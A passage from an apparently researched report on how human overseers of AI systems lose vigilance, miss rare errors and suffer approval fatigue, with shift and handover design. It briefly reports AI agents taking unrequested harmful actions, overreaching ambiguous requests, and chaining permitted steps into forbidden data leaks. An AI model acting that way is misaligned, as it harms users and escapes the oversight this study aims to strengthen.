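All these mammography results are observational, and such data can mislead. In the raw Norwegian data, radiologists caught 93.2% of cancers in the first three cases of a batch but only 83.7% after the 66th. Much of that gap probably arose because radiologists sometimes read a suspicious case first after a colleague told them about it. Backmann and colleagues therefore left the first three cases out of their model, but the practice would still have left fewer cancers later in the batch.

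The English researchers could check for this kind of bias because, in half of the trial that supplied their data, the two specialists read each batch in opposite orders. Recalls fell for both, so the order of the women could not have caused the decline. It also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, so it was not simply due to fast, strict readers working longer.

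*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for the randomised trial, proposed that two readers who go through a batch in the same order will both be tired when they reach the same women's mammograms. Reversing one reader's order should then increase the number of cancers that at least one of them catches. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the reversal had no effect. The median batch covered only 35 women, so the result counts against a harmful decline in short sessions but is little help in judging long ones.

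No check corrects for people being free to stop. A specialist who felt their attention slipping could take a break, so the data don't show how they would have performed without one. In the airport study, screeners ended 129 of 1,170 sessions early for reasons of their own. The results therefore show how well people inspect when they can stop, which is probably better than if a supervisor kept them at the screen.

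Mammogram readers also spend much of their time on other work. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), screening took up about 9% of the workdays available to radiologists at Norwegian breast centres in 2024. Results from mammogram readers may not hold for someone who reviews AI outputs full time.

### Why inspection differs from a laboratory watch

Mackworth's volunteers had one brief chance to notice each jump of the pointer. Speed and colleagues note that the longest signal in See and colleagues' meta-analysis lasted only 1.5 seconds, whereas an airport screener can stop the conveyor belt or run it backwards. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided. A moment's inattention slows screeners and mammogram readers down but doesn't necessarily make them miss something.

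Inspectors also largely set their own pace, and older field studies suggest that this affects whether they miss more over time. Ghylin and colleagues describe aircraft inspectors who spent four hours looking for flaws in metal, working at their own speed and taking breaks when they wanted. Their hits and false alarms did not change significantly between the first and second halves. By contrast, workers who checked chicken carcasses on a processing line improved at first, then slowly declined over more than an hour. Experts who looked for weeds from a moving helicopter detected almost half as many in the afternoon as in the morning. These jobs differ in many ways besides pace, however, and trained inspectors in another field study of aircraft parts detected fewer flaws as time went on.

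Expertise may make faster reading less harmful. Specialists can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that a medical image is abnormal, and this first impression guides the rest of their search. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also suggest that readers benefit from choosing when to rest and care more about finding cancer than volunteers care about an experimenter's signal. Their study did not test these explanations separately.

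Participants in the 2020 airport simulation maintained their performance even though they had no lives to protect and half of them had to work for an hour without a break. Motivation and freedom to stop may help, but neither seems necessary for an hour of steady inspection. Other possible explanations are the participants' professional experience, images that stayed in view and some control over how long they spent on each one. A heavy flow of images takes away part of that control, and screeners in the field lost the most detections when the flow was heavy.

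### Queue review and live monitoring

Studies of baggage screening and mammography are the most relevant to queue review. An employee who approves AI-written letters before they go out can pause and reread, much as a radiologist can return to an image. If they know the subject and control the pace, the evidence gives little reason to expect detection to fall sharply within the first hour, but it does suggest that they will work faster and flag less as time passes. A quota or a growing backlog could make the job more like baggage screening under a heavy workload.

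The comparison with visual inspection has limits. A screener looks for an object in a picture, while a reviewer of AI outputs may have to follow an argument or check a fact against a policy they remember. A convincing but false sentence may have no visible feature for an expert to spot. The inspection studies also don't show whether someone who reads long documents tires at the same rate as someone who makes a decision every ten seconds.

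These findings do not justify leaving someone to watch a fleet of robots for an hour, because a dangerous movement may be over in seconds. Field evidence on live monitoring is scarce. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only two real-world studies of radar operators. In a 1944 Royal Air Force report, detection fell after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. A later study mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators. Half an hour is therefore a reasonable point to start checking for missed events, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as a safe limit.

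On-request assistance fits neither group of studies well. Requests may be hours apart or arrive together, so the time since an overseer's last break is a poor measure of how much work they have done. Similarly, the European rule's 20-minute limit does not apply when the flow of images stops and starts.

Even within queue review, the number of decisions made in the same time can vary widely. In 20 minutes, a screener at 5.4 images a minute makes 108 decisions, a specialist who takes 36 seconds per mammogram makes about 33, and a reviewer who needs five minutes to check an AI agent's work makes four. A 20-minute limit would interrupt this last reviewer just as they were getting used to the material. Someone watching a live display for a three-second fault could miss it in the second minute, and a break at the 20th would be too late to prevent that.

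## Why do overseers miss errors when the AI is usually right?

Even a well-rested overseer ten minutes into a shift can approve a wrong output because almost all the earlier ones were right. Psychologists have studied three ways this happens. In automation complacency, people check a system less because it has been reliable. In automation bias, they accept its recommendation despite evidence against it. In the low-prevalence effect, which also occurs without automation, people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare.

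Discussions of AI oversight often merge complacency, automation bias and the effect of low prevalence, but they call for different remedies. A complacent overseer is paying attention to something else, whereas a biased one may see the contrary evidence and still accept the AI's output. An overseer affected by low prevalence does look for errors but, because they are rare, stops too early or wants too much proof.

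### Complacency, bias and rarity

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. In four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator, 40 people steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied.

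When monitoring was their only task, people in this experiment caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. They became complacent only when other work competed for their attention. This is a reason against giving someone who does live monitoring a second duty to keep them alert, at least if it takes their eyes off the display.

Automation bias takes two forms. People commit an omission error when they fail to act because the system gave no warning, and a commission error when they follow its wrong advice. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Simple practice does not eliminate complacency either.

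*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study of work that resembles queue review, in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians reviewing the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions. These figures do not show how many errors they would have caught in a colleague's draft, so automation bias may explain only part of the misses.

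*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closer to showing the bias itself. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects, which are faults in work that looks sound. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Others had evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

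In the classic experiment on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues used simulated baggage images and no automated advice. When they cut the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* attributes it largely to people needing stronger evidence before they report a target, which usually reduces false alarms too, and notes that people also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Some misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing the key for "nothing there".

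People are much more likely to miss very rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players seemed to adjust to how often each kind of item appeared, rather than to how often they found anything. An overseer may likewise catch an AI system's common mistakes but miss a kind that appears once in a thousand outputs.

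### When a better AI leaves fewer misses

These results might suggest that improving an AI system is self-defeating, because the overseer's detection gets worse as errors become rarer. Whether it is depends on which falls faster. The number of missed errors is:

missed errors = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − hit rate)

Suppose a developer cuts a system's error rate from 5% to 0.1%, and the share of errors the overseer catches falls from 92% to 27%, as in the game. These catch rates are only illustrative, because reviewing AI outputs is a different task from playing the game.

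| Per 10,000 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 92% | 27% |
| Errors caught | 460 | about 3 |
| Errors missed | 40 | about 7 |

The better system leaves far fewer missed errors, even with a much worse overseer. Even an overseer who caught nothing would miss only 10. In general, improving the AI raises the number of missed errors only if the overseer's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In Wolfe's experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose fourfold, so the number of missed targets fell by a factor of about 12. A modest improvement is easier to cancel out. If the error rate fell only from 5% to 2%, a rise in the miss rate from 8% to above 20% would increase the number of missed errors.

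Using the AI more can also cancel the benefit of the improvement. If the organisation responds by producing ten times as many outputs, the overseers miss about 73 errors instead of 40. They miss more errors than before once output exceeds about five and a half times the original volume.

The effect of an improvement also depends on which errors remain. Suppose that 10 of the original 500 errors were dangerous, and that the developer fixed only the other 490. If the frequent errors had kept the overseer alert enough to catch 92% of the dangerous ones, the overseer missed fewer than one on average before the improvement and misses about seven after it. But if overseers adjust separately to each kind of error, as the players seemed to, they were already missing most of the dangerous ones, and the improvement changes little.

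The overseer also spends much more time for each error caught. At a minute per output, checking 10,000 outputs takes about 167 hours, which works out to 22 minutes per error caught in the first case and about 62 hours in the second. An organisation might still spend that time to prevent a catastrophe, but it should not assume that the overseer will catch most of the remaining errors.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

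On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, with seconds to respond.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms, and not to brake hard if a crash had become unavoidable. Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's collision warning and emergency braking because the two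 systems' radars might interfere with each other. This left the operator as the remaining safeguard in an emergency.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

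The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It ruled out fatigue, and her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came within about the first 15 minutes on public roads, so long hours do not explain the lapse. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Unlike Parasuraman's participants, who neglected the automation because the experimenters had given them other tasks, the operator was distracted by a task of her own choosing.

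Uber could have discovered the problem earlier. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who broke the rule against using a phone. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash.

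About five months before the crash, Uber also removed the second operator from its test cars. That person had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Once a tablet had made the task simpler, Uber gave it to the driver, which let the company put more cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that this change increased the driver's workload and removed a safeguard, since a colleague might have spotted the hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and added a camera system that chimed and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

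The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak supervision among the contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this ordering because he considers a loss of vigilance inevitable after 72 routine trips. He argues that calling it "complacency" blames the operator's state of mind. The operator did choose to watch television, and many others presumably did not, but Green's objection still matters for anyone who designs such a job. A company that knows its staff will stop watching a reliable system, and has already caught 18 of them on their phones, cannot rely on operators' attention to prevent crashes.

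Adding a second person does not always help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which letting two people search together did not improve detection of rare targets. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled images for an AI system, and combining their judgments did not remove the prevalence effect. When targets made up 10% of the images, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining their judgments increased the misses further.

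How reviewers' judgments are combined explains part of this. If three independent reviewers each miss 55% of errors, a majority vote misses about 57%. If two such reviewers check each output and either can stop it, they miss only about 30%, though they also raise more false alarms. Test cars with a second operator used this second rule, since either operator could step in, but it only helped if the second operator was watching the road and willing to speak up.

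### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that write code or operate a computer often ask users for permission before acting. Answering these prompts is a form of queue review, but the user usually wants to get on with something else. Repeated prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this kind of oversight "degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging each step the agent takes, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them. Under that load, people rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a plan accurately describes what the agent will do. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they lose track of it and may lose the skill to judge it.

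They also argue that careless approvals can create a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thought. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever approval stops being a good sign that someone has scrutinised an action.

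Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because people evaluate a search engine's results but must authorise an agent's actions. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, since tired people rarely read explanations closely and may trust the system more because of them. Nor do they expect better-aligned systems to make oversight unnecessary, because training on human preferences reproduces the weaknesses of the people who give the ratings. The paper is an argument built on earlier research, some of it on other kinds of automation. It describes a potential feedback loop in which training makes users more likely to approve actions without scrutiny, but this claim has much weaker support than the claim that users already do so.

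Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are presumably safe. Many users have also arranged not to be asked, which is more telling. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that in effect let the agent run any code, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

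Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
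| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of what the classifier missed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, although people who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they had no projects of their own to protect, or more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier was better than manual review, and the comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it did not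 measure how often the classifier would block safe ones. Even so, fatigue seems to be only part of the problem, because most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts.

Smaller studies suggest the same. Before the main experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Based on interviews with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working, rather than growing trust.

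People still catch some things that machines overlook. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), one person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments. Of the errors that the team's "cog" agents introduced and someone on the team caught, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26%. Errors that nobody caught are not counted, so these figures are not hit rates. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical and scientific sense. Checking results this way may be a better use of an overseer than reading individual commands.

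### Fewer prompts

An organisation can let an automated check handle routine actions and send only suspicious ones to a person. This shortens the person's queue and makes real errors more common in it, which may reduce both fatigue and the tendency to miss rare errors.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a filter sends the overseer 89% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones. The overseer now sees about 508 actions instead of 10,000, and the share that are dangerous rises from 0.1% to about 1.8%. If the overseer would have caught 27% of the dangerous actions in the full queue, the filter helps only if they catch more than about 30% of those in the shorter queue, because 11% of the dangerous actions never reach them. If they catch 92% of the dangerous actions they see, they catch about eight of the 10 instead of about three.

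None of the experiments above measured how far detection recovers when a filter shortens the queue. Wolfe and colleagues improved detection of rare targets by inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but false alarms also rose. Anthropic's figures on real use offer some indirect support for automated checks. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Anthropic did not assign users to these modes at random, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

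Asking overseers to approve larger decisions may also help. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presented, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it does not show that they found more errors, because people can reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach.

The main risk is that the filter fails and nobody is watching. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous user requests. Users may also have little or no control over an automated reviewer, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

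### Prompts only for irreversible actions

Another way to shorten the queue is to interrupt people only when a mistake would be hard to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends matching human decisions to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. If an agent overwrites a file that has a backup, the user can restore it, but an agent should pause for approval before deleting a production database.

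This works only if the system can tell which actions are irreversible. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out. Sending code to a repository may be harmless or may leak it permanently, depending on whether the repository is public. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show users whether they could recover from the action.

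Harm can also build up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an agent's action may not contain the information needed to judge it. An agent might read a confidential file, summarise it and email the summary, and an overseer who saw only the last step might find nothing wrong. A prompt for an irreversible action therefore needs to show the steps that led up to it.

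The case for having people review only actions whose errors can't be repaired rests mostly on reasoning about the harm from missed errors. Even if reviewers were no better at catching errors, the errors that skipped review would be ones somebody could repair. But Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so a rare, well-chosen approval prompt may still fail if it looks like all the others. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed approval designs and found that most prompts in commercial products showed only a raw command on a single line.

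### A judgment before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and it gives the organisation a record to audit. Unlike the other two remedies, it acts directly on automation bias. A disagreement between the two answers shows the reviewer where to look, so they no longer have to search a plausible answer for a flaw.

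Slowing people down is unlikely to have the same effect. Forcing slower responses also failed to improve detection in Wolfe's experiments, so a compulsory delay before the "approve" button may achieve little. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A reviewer under pressure could also enter a token answer and then adopt the AI's.

An independent judgment can also be wrong for the same reason as the AI's. A radiologist who reads a mammogram before seeing the software's result is still looking for a rare cancer, so the low-prevalence effect still applies. If the radiologist and the software both miss the cancer, there is no disagreement to investigate.

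Forming a separate answer before seeing the AI's takes time, which limits where an organisation can use this remedy. A radiologist can reach a verdict on a mammogram in about a minute, but a programmer cannot write a whole program to check an agent's version. The programmer could instead write down beforehand which files the agent should change and what tests the result must pass, then compare the agent's work with that list. In live monitoring, overseers usually have no time to form a separate answer before the system acts.

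## How long should a shift be, and how should breaks be arranged?

An overseer's alertness depends on how recently they had a break, how long they have been on duty, what time it is, and how well they have slept. A rota can get one of these right and the others wrong. For example, someone who returns from a break at 4 a.m. on their fourth night shift in a row has rested from the screen but may still be badly short of sleep.

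Time since the last break governs the vigilance decrement, which a half-hour rest or even a short interruption can reduce.

A slower kind of tiredness also builds over the shift. Part of it comes from the work and part from being awake, because the need for sleep grows all day, including during breaks. An overseer who gets up at 6 a.m. and works from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. has been awake for 14 hours by the end of the shift, however many breaks they took.

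The body clock lowers alertness at night and makes it harder to sleep by day. The review *How to schedule night shift work* concludes that night work disrupts the body's daily rhythm, shortens sleep and makes people sleepier, though few studies have tested whether these effects explain later accidents and illness. Missed sleep also carries over from one day to the next as sleep debt. An ordinary break does not shift the body clock or make up for missed sleep, although a nap can make up for a little of it.

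### Accident risk and working hours

Most of the evidence on long hours and night work concerns injuries, which employers routinely record. These pooled estimates come from a meta-analysis of 29 studies.

| Comparison | Change in injury risk | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Night shift against morning shift | +36% | +15% to +60% | 14 |
| Afternoon or evening shift against morning shift | +12% | −24% to +64% | 9 |
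| Fourth night in a row against the first | +36% | +14% to +62% | 8 |
| Fourth morning in a row against the first | +9% | −10% to +32% | 6 |
| Shift of more than 12 hours against a shorter one | +34% | +4% to +51% | 3 |
| 90–119 minutes since a break against the first 30 | +62% | 0% to +162% | 3 |
| Break of 31–60 minutes against no break | −65% | −71% to −57% | 2 |

Risk rose substantially after the ninth hour on duty. *Shift and night work and long working hours*, a systematic review, reports that accident risk at around 12 hours is twice the risk at eight. But this doubling describes the end of a long shift, while the 34% in the table describes the shift as a whole. If the risk is one unit an hour for the first eight hours, then climbs evenly to two units in the twelfth, the last four hours contribute 1.25 + 1.5 + 1.75 + 2 = 6.5 units, and the whole shift 14.5. The average is about 1.21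 units an hour, 21% more than in an eight-hour shift, which is within the range of the pooled estimate.

Day and night shifts are hard to compare because the work also differs between them. On Norwegian drilling rigs, more injuries happened by day, when more people were working, but the injury rate among drilling crews was the same on both shifts. On rigs off Brazil, the risk was 51% higher in the dark. People who cannot tolerate night work may also leave it, which would make nights look safer than they would be for a newly appointed overseer.

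*Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* avoids some of these problems by comparing injured hospital employees with themselves on other days. The odds of injury were no higher during night shifts, but were 33% higher on shifts that followed a night shift, which suggests that lost sleep can raise the risk of injury a day later. The odds were also 23% higher on shifts of at least 12 hours. But the study compared whole days, and a 12-hour shift has 50% more hours in which to get hurt than an 8-hour shift, so this does not show that each hour was more dangerous.

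Extreme hours have clearer effects. *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, another meta-analysis, includes research on medical interns, who had 2.3 times the risk of a car crash after shifts averaging 24 hours or more. A slightly longer week seems to matter much less. Incidents were 15% more common among people who worked 41 to 48 hours a week than among those who worked 35 to 40, but the difference could have been due to chance. It shrank to 2% when the reviewers kept only the seven studies with a moderate risk of bias.

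Folkard and Lombardi (2006), in *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours*, point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Bhopal, the grounding of the Exxon Valdez and the loss of the ferry Estonia all happened in the early hours. Investigators attributed them at least partly to fatigue or human error. But these cases are a poor guide to how much risk night work adds, because they leave out the nights when tired people made no serious mistake.

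None of these figures measures how many AI errors a tired overseer would miss. A nurse's injury may result from lifting a patient or handling a needle, and an overseer does neither. The injury figures may well understate the effect of fatigue on live monitoring. Watching a quiet display is much like the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person waits for a signal and responds as quickly as possible. Researchers often use that task to measure sleep loss because performance on it reliably worsens when people are short of sleep. A reviewer who sets their own pace may compensate for fatigue by working more slowly, as long as the queue permits.

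### Limits for controllers and nuclear operators

Operators in a nuclear control room watch a largely automated plant, so their job is closer to overseeing a reliable AI system than the busier work of air traffic controllers is.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets air traffic controllers' hours in an order that includes *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities*. American nuclear plants must follow eCFR's *Work hours*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, cannot regulate, but its policy limits continuous work, which neither American rule does.

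| | US controllers | IFATCA policy | US nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous time at the position | No figure | 2 hours, or 90 minutes at a radar or visual display | No figure |
| Break after that time | "Reasonable duration" | At least 30 minutes, away from the working environment | No figure |
| Longest working day | 10 hours of operational work | 7.5 hours, including breaks | 16 hours in any 24 |
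| Rest between shifts | 10 hours, or 12 after a midnight shift | 11 hours | 10 hours, or 8 when a crew changes schedule |
| Longer rest | 30 hours in every 7 days | – | 34 hours in every 9 days |
| Weekly limit | Six shifts without a day off | 32 hours on average, including breaks | 72 hours in any 7 days, plus a minimum number of days off or a 54-hour average |

The American rules mainly address long shifts and lost sleep and leave breaks during the shift to supervisors. IFATCA's 90-minute limit is roughly where risk increases greatly in the pooled injury data, but that estimate comes from only three studies. The limit is also three times as long as the half-hour after which detection fell in Mackworth's clock experiment.

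Sleep research has influenced the FAA's rules on rest between shifts. *Bulletin 1* (2016), from the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), explained a new nine-hour minimum before day shifts. A mathematical model of fatigue had predicted that an extra hour available for sleep at night would improve performance the next day and on later midnight shifts. In April 2024, a panel of scientists recommended 10 to 12 hours between shifts, and possibly more before a midnight shift. The FAA then ordered at least 10 hours before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift (FAA, 2024).

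Robards reports for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine that the panel also wanted to abolish a common rotation called the 2-2-1, in which controllers work two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and then a night shift. A controller who finishes a morning shift at 1:30 p.m. can start the night shift at 11:30 p.m. the same day under a 10-hour rule, or at 1:30 a.m. under a 12-hour rule. In both cases the rest falls in the afternoon and evening, when many people struggle to sleep, so the number of hours off doesn't fully measure the chance to sleep.

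FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended the 12-hour rest before midnight shifts for the whole of 2026 but kept the 12 hours after them. The agency told FLYING magazine (*FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*) that 10 hours of rest matched industry standards and gave it more flexibility to staff busy evenings. NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025) attributed the change to a shortage of controllers that would take time to fix. Neither explanation relies on new evidence about sleep. An organisation with too few overseers is likely to face the same pressure to relax its rest rules, so it needs to work out how many people those rules require before it adopts them.

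In its 1982 guidelines, *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked nuclear plants to employ enough operators for a normal eight-hour day and 40-hour week. For unexpected problems and long shutdowns, it allowed up to 16 hours in a day, 24 in two days and 72 in a week. The present rule incorporates those guidelines with limited changes, according to an NRC guide to the rule. It now allows 26 hours in two days but requires a longer break between shifts.

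These numbers do not mark a point where operators begin to miss more. In the systematic review, accident risk doubles well before 16 hours, so 16 hours makes sense only as an outer limit for emergencies and absent colleagues. The required days off matter more for ordinary rotas. Operators must average at least one day off a week on eight-hour shifts, two on 10-hour shifts and two and a half on 12-hour shifts, which limits their average week to 48, 50 and 54 hours respectively. Security staff on 12-hour shifts get three days off, which limits them to 48 hours.

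### Eight hours or twelve?

Twelve-hour shifts have practical advantages over eight-hour ones. If four crews share a seat around the clock, each works an average of 42 hours a week. That takes 3.5 twelve-hour shifts or 5.25 eight-hour shifts, so people on the longer shifts get twice as many days off and commute less. There are also two handovers a day instead of three, or 365 fewer a year. An overseer following a slow-moving problem is more likely to see it through.

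The main argument against 12-hour shifts is that risk rises late in the shift. In the example above, where risk doubles by the twelfth hour, two 12-hour shifts carry 29 units of risk a day and three eight-hour shifts carry 24. Safety alone would justify the longer shifts only if the one handover they avoid each day caused as much harm as five ordinary hours of work. A handover in the middle of an emergency could do that, but a quiet, well-organised one seems unlikely to.

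Long night shifts are harder to defend. The hours between 3 and 6 a.m. are the ninth, tenth and eleventh of a shift from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m., but only the fifth, sixth and seventh of a shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. The longer shift therefore puts the worst time of day near the end, when people have been working longest. It also leaves the overseer only 12 hours to travel, eat and sleep before the next shift.

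A 12-hour shift leaves little room for delays. If a colleague fails to turn up and the overseer stays two more hours, the shift becomes 14 hours long, compared with 10 for an eight-hour shift. Overtime can also take up the extra days off that made the schedule attractive. NATCA's *MOU with FAA on Fatigue and Basic Watch Schedules* (2024) bars the FAA from making air traffic controllers work overtime on their days off more than two weeks in a row unless they volunteer.

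An eight-hour shift is the better starting point for live monitoring, especially at night. A 12-hour day shift is easier to justify for on-request assistance if requests are infrequent and overseers can rest properly between them. Queue review rarely needs long shifts or night work, provided the organisation can hold outputs until morning.

The evidence conflicts on how to arrange unavoidable night work. Injury risk rises over successive nights, which favours short runs of two or three nights. But *Shift and night work and long working hours* suggests that people who work only nights may be at less risk than those who rotate, because their body clocks adjust. That adjustment probably depends on keeping similar hours on days off, which many people with families will not do. Permanent nights may suit volunteers, but short runs are safer for everyone else. An organisation with offices in several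 time zones may be able to avoid night work by passing tasks to offices where it is daytime.

### Handovers

A handover is risky because the outgoing overseer knows things that the display does not show. They may have seen a robot hesitate three times at the same shelf, or decided to ignore an alarm because a technician was working nearby. A colleague who doesn't know this may dismiss the fourth hesitation as a one-off, or go on ignoring the alarm after the technician has left. The outgoing overseer also has to explain all this at the end of the shift, when they are most tired and want to go home.

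The nuclear work-hours rule describes shift turnover as the activities needed to transfer information and responsibility safely, such as discussing the status of equipment and of tests still under way. For an AI system, a good handover would cover:

- what the system is doing now, including any tasks it is partway through
- what has gone wrong or looked odd during the shift, even if it seemed to resolve itself
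- which interventions are in force, such as a speed limit or a switched-off feature, and when to lift them
- which alarms, requests or cases are still open, and who is dealing with them
- what has changed in the system, its settings or its surroundings.

The incoming overseer should then repeat the main points, look at the live display with their colleague and say aloud that they have taken over. The outgoing overseer remains responsible until then. If something urgent happens during the handover, the outgoing overseer should deal with it before finishing the briefing.

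A rota has to allow time for handovers. Under an older edition of the FAA order, managers had to overlap shifts as far as possible so that controllers could do most briefings without overtime. The nuclear rule lets plants leave handovers between shifts out of the hours they count, so an operator near the limit does not have to rush a handover to stay within it. Plants must still count time spent waiting for a late colleague and handovers within a shift.

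In queue review, reviewers can hand over most of the information through the written record. A reviewer who leaves a difficult case half finished should pass on the evidence they have checked but perhaps not their provisional verdict, since the next reviewer may anchor on it.

### Managing fatigue beyond hour limits

An overseer can comply with every limit and still arrive exhausted because of a sick child or noisy neighbours. Fatigue risk management is meant to address such cases by predicting fatigue, looking for signs of it and acting on them. According to the NRC's guide, a nuclear plant's programme consists of a policy, procedures, training, record-keeping, reporting and audits.

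A fatigue model uses shift times and likely sleep times to estimate how alert a typical person would be at each hour. The designers of the nine-hour rule for controllers used this method to compare two schedules before anyone worked the new one. Managers can use such a model to check whether a proposed rota leaves people at their sleepiest during the busiest hour, but they can't use it to detect that a particular overseer slept for only three hours last night.

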